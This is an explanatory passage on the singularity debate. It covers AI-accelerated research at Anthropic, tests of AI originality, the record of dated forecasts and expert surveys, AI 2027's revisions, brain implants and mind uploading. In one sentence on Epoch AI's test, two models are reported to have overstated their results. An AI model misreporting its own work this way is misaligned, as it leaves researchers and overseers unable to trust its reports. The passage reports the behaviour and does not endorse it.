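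Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Benzinga (2026), the company's August risk report put the speed-up below that threshold, but with less confidence than before because its models were close to the maximum scores on its tests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers, and that the company has since told prospective investors it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has an incentive to report fast progress because it attracts investors, but also an incentive not to, because admitting it brings expensive obligations.

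The evidence makes it likely that AI was speeding up Anthropic's development by late 2026, and a speedup factor between 1.4 and 2 fits most of what METR could publish. Google DeepMind's index stayed steady, so the same may not be true of the whole industry.

### Can AI do original research?

An AI system that only carries out other people's ideas could still speed up research, but it could not design its successor alone. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether two models, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weak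 evidence about whether they can invent one. The test covers a single method, and most human researchers would probably also fail to match a particular colleague's best idea on demand.

In July, Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay on the two cases, explains that the usual benchmarks miss this weakness because they use narrow tasks whose success is easy to verify. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on answers that differ from their own. But METR found the same pattern in November. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered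 none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Mathematics is the best evidence on the other side. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an algebra problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 87 years. Terence Tao noted that anyone can verify the counterexample very quickly, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Clark also cites AI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a Millennium Prize problem and of the AI-generated proof announced in September. These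 systems plainly can have ideas that experts missed. But people had already stated the problems, and a computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment. The successes also came from many attempts. OpenAI's October manuscripts solved or advanced 372 of the approximately 4,000 problems that the company had given its model. In AI research, someone has to decide which question is worth asking, and it may take weeks of computing time to discover that an answer is wrong.

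Anthropic answers that AI seldom advances through great new ideas. Years pass between inventions like the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and in the meantime researchers mostly make systems larger, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, machines with poor research taste could still do most AI research. It would also explain how Anthropic could speed up while models were failing tests of originality, but not how progress would continue if the current approach reached its limit and only a new idea could replace it.

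### Sixty years without evidence?

At the end of November 2025, El Louadi (2025) argued in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that there had been "exactly zero instances" of the intelligence explosion Good had described sixty years earlier. He wrote that no system had kept improving itself without either needing human direction or soon levelling off, that people had invented every major new design, and that progress had followed smooth curves with no sign of acceleration. He added that costs kept rising while gains shrank.

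His evidence on acceleration was weak even then. One of his charts shows a straight line for observed progress, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a known formula relating computing power to performance, so it would stay straight however the models performed. As evidence of shrinking gains, he used a multiple-choice test on which annual improvements fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Scores cannot exceed 100 percent, so improvements had to shrink as models approached the top.

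Later evidence contradicts him on acceleration. METR's figures indicate that Anthropic's progress sped up from October 2025, shortly before he wrote, and that AI was probably the main reason a year later. His claim about autonomy holds up better. Anthropic says it has not reached full recursive self-improvement, and its staff told METR that AI mostly assists them. In tests by Epoch AI and Kirgis's team, models did poorly at the part of research that people still direct.

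The measurements also cover too short a time to test Good's central claim, that each improvement brings the next one sooner. A feedback loop that soon dies out could produce a one-time doubling from one steady pace to another. An intelligence explosion would need the pace to keep doubling, with AI responsible each time.

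## Predicted dates and how they have fared

Good, Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil all put dates on their forecasts, and some of those dates have passed. They were often clearer about the year than about what would happen.

| Forecast | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | By 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | A $10 million supercomputer powerful enough for a humanlike mind | Before 2010 | Power reached in 2003, but no such mind by 2010 |
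| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1999 | Robots as intelligent as people | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | Human-level AI that passes a Turing test | 2029 | Open, though AI has passed short tests |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good based his date on judgement rather than on a trend. He called the outcome only "more probable than not", so one miss is weak evidence that he forecast badly. The prediction was still far off, since no computer in 2000 could hold a sensible conversation.

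Moravec estimated how much computing a program would need to do the work of the human retina, scaled the figure up to the whole brain, and got ten trillion operations per second. He used the falling cost of computing to predict that a supercomputer would reach this speed by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. The hardware came early. Virginia Tech's System X, a supercomputer that cost about $5 million, passed that speed in 2003, and the Xbox Series X, a $499 games console, did so in 2020. But nobody in 2010 knew how to turn that much computing power into a humanlike mind. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec multiplied his estimate for the brain by ten and forecast robots with the abilities of a lizard in 2010, a mouse in 2020, a monkey in 2030 and a person in 2040.

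Vinge also relied largely on the hardware trend. A blog post, *How's that Singularity coming along?*, quotes him conceding that AI enthusiasts had been promising superhuman machines for thirty years. To avoid a deadline that kept moving, he wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. His prediction will be hard to judge because AI now solves mathematical problems that defeated experts for decades but does badly at open-ended research, so people could still be arguing about it in 2031. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he later considered that he might be wrong. He thought slower progress might let people catch up with their own technology, but might also make humanity less likely to survive the century.

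Kurzweil's 2029 forecast has the clearest test, because in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $10,000 on it. Three judges will each hold two-hour text interviews with the computer and three people. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human and rank at least as high for humanness as two of the three people. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that people took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 percent of five-minute tests when it was instructed to play a character, but two hours of questioning by a determined judge is a much harder test.

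Kurzweil expected that in 2045, $1,000 would buy as much computing power as all human brains combined. Spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times that power annually, which he took to be the singularity. At the pace computing has improved since 2000, $1,000 will not buy the equivalent of all human brains until about 2070 at the earliest. The calculation behind 2045 therefore no longer supports that date, although better software could make up for slower hardware. Kurzweil still kept the date in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

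### How Kurzweil's earlier predictions turned out

In 2010 Kurzweil graded 147 predictions he had made in 1999 about 2009. He marked 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and claimed a success rate of 86 percent. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and had volunteers grade them. A little over 40 percent of their verdicts were "true" or "weakly true", and about as many were "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and the volunteers judged more than half of them plainly false.

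The scores differ mainly because Kurzweil reads his predictions generously. He had forecast a supercomputer capable of 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009. The fastest that year reached less than a tenth of that speed, but Kurzweil replied that Google's computers together counted as one supercomputer. He also tended to give himself credit when a technology existed, though he had often predicted that it would be in common use. The volunteers' grades are the better guide to how much to trust his next forecast, because readers in 1999 had only his words to go on. Many of his failed predictions did come true later, such as telephones that translate speech, so he was often too early rather than wrong about the direction. But predicting smaller and more portable computers was easier than predicting human-level AI, and neither score is much evidence about his forecast for 2029.

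### Fifteen to twenty-five years away

Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a broader study of AI predictions in 2012. It covered 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and the predictions that had already failed were much like those still open.

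One possible explanation is that 15 to 25 years is close enough to interest people but too far away for anyone to check soon. Kevin Kelly popularized another suggestion, that people predict wonderful technologies will arrive just in time for their own old age. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045. Armstrong and Sotala also tested this suggestion and found no such pattern in the data as a whole.

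Armstrong and Sotala argued that experts become good at forecasting when they get quick feedback and can split a problem into parts. Someone who predicts when human-level AI will arrive gets feedback only once, and may die before it comes. This is a good reason to distrust any single date, whoever gives it, but it doesn't show that the dates are too early, because forecasters without feedback could just as easily predict dates that are too late.

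### What AI researchers expect

In a survey published in 2017, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences how likely a version of Good's argument was to be broadly correct. In this version, if AI did nearly all research, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Half the respondents thought the argument unlikely to be correct (24 percent "unlikely" and 26 percent "quite unlikely"), 29 percent thought it likely (17 percent "likely" and 12 percent "quite likely"), and 21 percent rated its chances "about even".

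Researchers have also given dates. The table shows the median year by which they thought human-level AI had a 50 percent chance of existing.

| Survey | When researchers answered | Median year | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040 | about 27 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

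The first survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), asked when machines would be able to do most human professions as well as a typical person, a lower standard than the other surveys used. The mean answer was 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could pick any year up to 5000 and a few very late dates raised the mean.

AI Impacts, a research group, repeatedly surveys researchers on when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) surveyed 2,778 researchers and used almost the same questions as earlier rounds, so a change in wording doesn't explain the twelve-year jump from 2022. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group published the latest results only in September 2026,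 when the answers were more than 18 months old. About 10 percent of the nearly 20,000 people invited had replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. In the latest round, researchers asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a median of 2098, 56 years later than the 2042 median for every task. The two forecasts make little sense together, since machines that can do every task can also do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. The published medians also depend on analysts' choices. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that respondents give only three pairs of years and probabilities for each milestone. Analysts then fit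 a curve to each person's answers and decide how to combine the curves. The change between rounds is therefore better evidence than any one forecast year. It shows that researchers have sharply revised their expectations, but not that the new ones are right.

### Panels of forecasters

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May 2026 survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. The panel considered an AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If that happened, the expert's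 median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance that it would happen before 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

Both years leave out the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen this century. Including it moves the experts' halfway point to the late 2050s. There is no earlier LEAP median because the institute had not asked for AGI dates before. It did repeat a question about how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-point scale where 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, experts who answered both times moved from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters from 7.50 to 7.89.

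Results from such panels are easy to misread. Early reports presented another LEAP figure, 23 percent, as the experts' estimate of the chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The panel had instead estimated what share of its own members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario was the best match. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected its wording after criticism.

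Other researchers expect AGI much sooner, or think it is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. In the poll, 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent in three to five, though 52 percent thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll was small, and its definition of AGI required only that a system match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Some of the gap between these answers and forecasts of 2050 therefore comes from different definitions of AGI.

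### Short-range forecasts have been too slow

Forecasts about the next year or two are easier to check, and recent ones have mostly underestimated AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI to score 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030 on a test of very hard programming problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) puts the best score at 53 percent by the end of 2025.

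The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. In 2025, LEAP's experts at the optimistic end gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve one of the seven, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040, while those at the pessimistic end gave 30 percent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem.

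Todd, who has argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, while experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected in six months took six to eighteen. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect so far on employment or economic output.

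Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later made about equally accurate predictions for 2025. The two groups disagreed less about how quickly test scores would rise than about what high scores would lead to, so a few more years of rising scores may not settle when human-level AI will arrive.

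### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), the best-known recent forecast, lays out steps that people can check along the way. It describes a future in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had left OpenAI over safety concerns. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction.

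*AI 2027* gave 2027 as the most likely single year, but its authors' median forecasts were somewhat later. The most likely year can come before the median when a forecast peaks early and has a long tail of later dates. A reader who took the title as a firm prediction would therefore judge the scenario more harshly than its authors would.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, checked its first year in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75 percent. By mid-2025 the best score on a programming test was 74.5 percent, against 85 in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at an annual rate of about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. Like Kurzweil, Lifland and Kokotajlo were marking their own work, but they published each prediction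 and how they scored it. Grouping the predictions by category gave an average of 58 to 66 percent, while counting each one separately gave 75 or 84. On the length of programming tasks that AI could complete, progress could be judged either on schedule or a third too slow, because the scenario's original graph contained an error.

The authors have revised their dates several times:

| When | Milestone | Forecast |
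|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI automates programming, then becomes superintelligent | Most likely in 2027 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Fully autonomous programming | Early 2030s |
| | Superintelligence | About 2034 |
| April 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human programmers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | AI that a company would keep over all its human researchers | Even odds before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
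| November 2026 | The same | Probably in 2027 (all authors of the update) |

When the dates moved back at the end of 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario (tportal, *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?*). By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had shortened their forecasts again because AI was improving at programming faster than they had expected (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

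METR's report on Anthropic prompted the November change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from the report that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months later in the scenario. They assume in their forecast that nobody deliberately slows development.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched the speed-up, the median date for an AI that could replace all human researchers became February 2027. A model that has just missed so badly is weak evidence for a date three months away. The team's simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the team says it could not reach strong conclusions about why the model had failed. The METR estimate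 also has a wide range, and Anthropic removed much of the evidence behind it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in that community, most people expect the extreme dangers in a few years rather than a few months. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of an AI that could replace all human researchers in 2027 somewhat below half.

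In about a year, the same forecasters pushed their dates back by several years and then brought them forward again. This is partly to their credit, since they said in advance what they would measure and revised their dates when the measurements changed. The revisions also show how sensitive the dates are to a few months of data. Anyone will be able to check the latest date by the end of 2027, because a company that no longer needed its human researchers would be hard to overlook.

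### The case against forecasting

Fisher and Severini object to the whole practice of predicting dates. They argue that anyone who says AGI is coming soon must show that a non-biological intelligence is possible and that people could recognise it, that the patterns of history will hold, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. In their view, these are mostly beliefs about history and philosophy, on which computer scientists have no special authority, and historians, philosophers and political theorists should have more say. They also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who declined to estimate AI's economic effects more than ten years ahead.

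They think expert surveys hide these beliefs. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments and relied on expert surveys instead. But about 68 percent of the respondents in his survey with Müller came from conferences the two had organised, and only 31 percent of those invited replied. People who answer questions about AGI probably already take the idea seriously.

That is a strong objection to the Müller and Bostrom survey. It is weaker against AI Impacts, which invites people because they have published at major AI venues, although its low response rate leaves room for the same bias. The objection also implies that singularitarian ideas led experts to overestimate progress, but on the questions since resolved they mostly underestimated it. Fisher and Severini also repeat Acemoglu's argument that systems trained on human behaviour will not outperform humans, which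 AI's results in mathematics have since contradicted. Their most useful warning is that forecasts can influence what happens. If companies and governments believe AGI is inevitable, they will race to build it first, which makes an early date more likely.

The economist John Quiggin is more dismissive. In October 2026, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) compared superhuman AI to fusion power, which is proverbially always twenty years away. Most of the post is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, which he thinks anticipated nearly everything people now say about AI and growth. He argued that computing and communication had changed enormously but transport had hardly improved. His copy of the book had taken six weeks to arrive from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for one to come by steamship. He also argued that recent biotechnology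 had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

The comparison with fusion fits the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, but not Kurzweil's. He has predicted 2029 since 1999, and that date is now three years away. The comparison also doesn't fit the AI Impacts surveys, where the expected wait fell by 27 years while eight years passed.

Quiggin (2026) makes a stronger, economic argument in *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He asks how much more computing people buy when it gets cheaper. If the price halves and they buy twice as much, their spending and computing's share of the economy stay the same, which according to Quiggin is roughly what has happened for decades. If they buy more than twice as much, the share grows, and with superintelligent agents computing could take over the economy. Otherwise, AI may transform fields such as programming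 and mathematics but leave many others almost untouched, and most of the money spent on data centres will be lost. Quiggin finds the second outcome slightly more plausible but says nobody can be sure.

His argument shows only that explosive growth in machines' abilities need not lead to explosive economic growth, not that machines cannot improve themselves. People can check it without agreeing on what intelligence is. According to Todd, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a rate of $100 billion a year by July 2026, which superforecasters had not expected even by December. That is only about a third of one percent of US economic output.

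## Merging with machines and uploading minds

A very fast rise in machine intelligence need not change human beings. Kurzweil expects it to, because he counts medicine and brain science as information technologies, which should improve as quickly as computing does. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that medicine will defeat ageing, and that in the 2030s people will then connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud. He expects the artificial part of each mind to soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and people to have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

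### Longer lives, then larger minds

According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), Kurzweil expects people to reach "longevity escape velocity" by 2030, after which medicine would add more than a year of life expectancy for every year that passes. A woman of 70 who can expect fifteen more years would then still expect at least fifteen at 71. He thinks the first person who will live to 1,000 may already have been born. That would take more than good medicine for old age, because even if everyone kept a young adult's risk of death, about one in a thousand each year, only 37 percent would survive another thousand years.

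Life expectancy has so far risen much more slowly than Kurzweil predicts. A 65-year-old American could expect to live about 14 more years in 1950 and 19.6 in 2019, a gain of about one month a year. His prediction requires twelve times that pace within about three years. He relies on AI to find treatments quickly, but showing that a treatment lengthens life means waiting to see how long people live.

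In 2009 he also said that by 2024 technology could return him to a biological age of forty. "This doesn't seem to have worked out," the science writer Adam Becker writes in "Machines of Loving Grace", a chapter of his book *More Everything Forever*.

Kurzweil relies on nanobots to link the brain to the cloud. In an interview with Martin Ford, reprinted in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, he described sending medical nanorobots into the bloodstream. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* quotes him as saying that later versions would enter the brain "noninvasively" through the capillaries. Nobody has built such a device or shown how billions of them would get power, shed heat and exchange signals with particular neurons.

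The millionfold figure seems to come from the price of computing. In Kurzweil's account, price-performance doubles about every sixteen months, which makes a thousandfold gain in a little over thirteen years. Computing capacity thousands of times the brain's in the early 2030s would therefore be millions of times the brain's by 2045. But this is the capacity of the computers, and what a person could do with them would depend on the link to them.

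### Brain implants so far

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, makes the best-known brain implant. In *The Merge*, Vance describes the company's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed and moves a computer cursor by thinking. Vance also reports that Musk sees such implants as a step towards merging humans with machines.

The implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a hair, which a robot inserts into the part of the brain that controls movement. That is one electrode for every 84 million neurons in the brain. A month after Arbaugh's operation in January 2024, most of the threads had come loose. Investor.bg's *Neuralink получи зелена светлина да имплантира чипа си във втори пациент* reports that, according to Arbaugh, the company told him only about 15 percent had stayed in place, partly because his brain moved up to three times as much as the engineers expected.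 Software changes restored much of the implant's function, and surgeons planned to place the threads deeper in the next patient.

Later patients have done better. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* collects the company's own figures from January 2026, when it had 21 participants. Several controlled a cursor at 8 to 10 bits per second, about what an able-bodied person manages with a mouse, and some typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that by late November the company had worked with more than 30 people and had permission from US regulators for a larger "pivotal" trial in patients with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement.

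These results matter a great deal to people who cannot move, but they don't show anyone becoming more intelligent, since a healthy person can already do the same things with a mouse. A better implant may not help much either. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argued in 2025 that people take in about a billion bits per second through their senses but think and act at only about ten, so the brain itself would be the bottleneck. Kurzweil can reply that he wants to add layers of cortex that think alongside the old ones, rather than send messages faster. Such layers would have to write detailed signals into the brain as well as read them. Neuralink's patients use their implants almost entirely for reading brain signals, and nobody knows what signals would make a thought in the cloud feel like one's own.

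### Copying a brain

Proponents of mind uploading want to leave the biological brain behind by copying its structure into a computer model that runs as the same mind. The usual technical name for this is whole brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation produces the right outputs by any method, while an emulation produces them by reproducing the causes inside the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would have the memory or know that it was missing. The chatbot that Kurzweil made from his late father's writings is also a simulation by this standard.

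Emulation starts with a scan. Technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The procedure destroys the brain. Scanning a human brain would produce one to three zettabytes of images, or one to three billion terabytes.

Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice and finds its synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another. The result is a wiring map, or connectome. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the largest complete connectome yet, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains more than 166,000 neurons (Leong, 2026, *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*). The other figures below are from Zanichelli and colleagues.

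| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | All, in about ten animals | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Scanned, tracing under way | About 80 percent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | 166,000 | All, in both sexes | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 percent | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007 percent | Very small samples |

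The human sample is one cubic millimetre of cortex. It contains about 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104.

The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the original roundworm project to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish. At that rate, mapping all the neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Maximilian Schons, who helped write the 2025 report, is more hopeful in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. He thinks new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, while a 2023 estimate for the Wellcome Trust was up to 17 years and billions of dollars. One of these methods swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can image it, and another uses AI to check the tracing. His figure works out to $1.43 a neuron, or about $120 billion for a human brain if its neurons were no harder to trace.

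Next, modellers need equations for how each neuron responds to its inputs, and the wiring supplies only some of the numbers in them. Recordings from a living brain can supply more, but no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Such recordings may never be possible in a person, so researchers would have to infer how the neurons behaved from the preserved tissue alone.

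Running the finished model looks like the easiest stage. Zanichelli and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a shorter online version of the report, estimates that a human-scale model would need about ten billion billion operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory. The largest supercomputers already have that much memory, though moving data between their processors would be difficult. Researchers have simulated networks nearly the size of a human brain, but with invented wiring and very simple neurons.

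### What the fly experiments tested

The start-up Eon Systems said in March 2026 that it had connected an emulated fruit fly brain to a simulated body, which walked, groomed and fed. The company aims to emulate a mouse brain within two years and eventually a human one. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* pointed out that Eon had released the brain model, which came from a 2024 paper, but not the connection to the body. The mouse deadline is also hard to believe, since it falls about three years before anyone could map a mouse brain even on Schons's schedule.

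After the male fly's connectome was released in September, programmers made virtual flies play *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) answered that "we have not uploaded flies". The *Beat Saber* fly had trained on a single song and barely used what it saw. In other projects, programmers had trained so much extra software that the fly's wiring hardly mattered. Mineault also listed what a connectome leaves out, including the strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron.

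Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran a much stricter test in October. They built a network of 172,433 simple model neurons from a female fly's wiring, took all other parameters from the 2024 model, and did not train the network. Placed in a simulated body, it steered the fly around obstacles to 95 percent of 32 odour sources. When they shuffled which neurons connected to which, keeping each neuron's number of connections, the simulated fly reached only 18 percent.

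This is good evidence that the wiring matters, but the researchers wrote the steering rule by hand. The rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right, and the network supplied one number that set how strongly the fly approached. In a smaller arena with three odour sources, flies with shuffled wiring reached an average of 0.1 sources. When the researchers fixed that number themselves, the same flies reached an average of 2.55.

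Of fifteen pathways with known effects in real flies, only seven passed every test. In the model, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive its muscle, because in the animal the two cells also share an electrical connection, which the map doesn't record. An odour set off 68 percent of the cells in one memory centre, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a living fly, until the researchers weakened one class of synapse to 15 percent of its strength. The model also has no neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole circuits behave.

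Supporters of emulation reply that these are gaps in the data that better scans can fill. New staining methods can label the proteins that set a synapse's strength, and researchers could learn from experiments on worms, fish and flies to predict how a neuron behaves from how it looks. Supporters also point out that brains tolerate errors. In Minnick's network, the fly still reached 2.5 of the three sources after losing a random fifth of its neurons, but it reached none after losing the best-connected 1 percent.

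Flies are an easy case, however, because their brains are much alike and most of their behaviour is inborn, so a map of one fly's brain represents any other fairly well. A human upload has to preserve what one person learned over a lifetime. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2025, and about 70 percent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. But the median respondent put the chance of recovering memories from a preserved brain at only about 40 percent. Schons and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* both estimate that a human emulation is a few decades away. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that the end of the 2030s was a conservative date for uploading.

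Becker objects more fundamentally that a brain is not a computer. A computer's program is separate from its hardware, so anyone can move it to another machine. In a brain, learning alters the tissue, so there is no program to move. This is a good objection to talk of "downloading" a mind, but a weaker one to emulation, which would copy the tissue. Forecasters use computers to model the weather, which isn't a computer either. But Searle, who devised the Chinese room, argued that just as a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, a simulated brain might behave correctly and feel nothing.

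### Would it be the same person?

Suppose the emulation works, is conscious, remembers your childhood and agrees that it is you. Moravec thought this was enough to make it you. In *Mind Children* he defined a person as the pattern and process in the head and body, and called the rest "mere jelly". On the broader view, which philosophers call psychological continuity, a later person is you if their memories, intentions and character descend from yours in the right way.

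The possibility of copying is a problem for the view that a person would survive uploading. If a scanner could read your brain without harming it, you would still be there after the scan, and a second being with your memories would start running on a computer. You wouldn't think you had moved into the machine, or agree to die because the copy was doing well. Destroying your brain during the scan wouldn't change the copy, so it is hard to see how that could turn the copy into you. Susan Schneider makes a similar argument in *Artificial You* (2019), concluding that people who upload themselves would probably die and leave a duplicate.

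Gradual replacement suggests instead that a person could survive uploading. Chalmers imagines a patient who has 1 percent of his brain replaced each month by parts that do the same job. After a hundred months no biological brain remains, yet it seems absurd that he died in any particular month. Chalmers asks why, if the patient survives this, he wouldn't survive the same replacement over a few hours. Kurzweil also relies on gradual change, adding that the body constantly replaces its own atoms. He predicts that the biological part of a merged mind would eventually be so small that its loss would barely matter.

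The weakness of the gradual replacement argument is that many harmless steps can add up to a large change, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. The body also replaces its parts with more of the same living tissue, so this natural process doesn't show that a person could survive a change to silicon. Eric Olson and other philosophers who think we are animals would say that a human organism has ended somewhere along the way, even if the machine has the person's memories.

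Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people are mistaken to care whether a future person is strictly them. If two copies carry on your memories and plans, they can't both be you, because they are not each other, but each has everything you would have wanted from survival. On Parfit's view, uploading may be about as good as living on even if the upload isn't strictly you. Many people find that hard to accept when they imagine being scanned. Experiments can't settle whether the person survives, since the upload would report that it had survived in either case. Chalmers said he would accept gradual uploading if given the choice, but he was less sure about the other kinds, which seems sensible.

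### Information without a body

Hayles began *How We Became Posthuman* with her shock at a scene in Moravec's book. In it, a robot surgeon removes a patient's brain layer by layer, copying each layer into a computer, until the skull is empty and the patient wakes in a machine.

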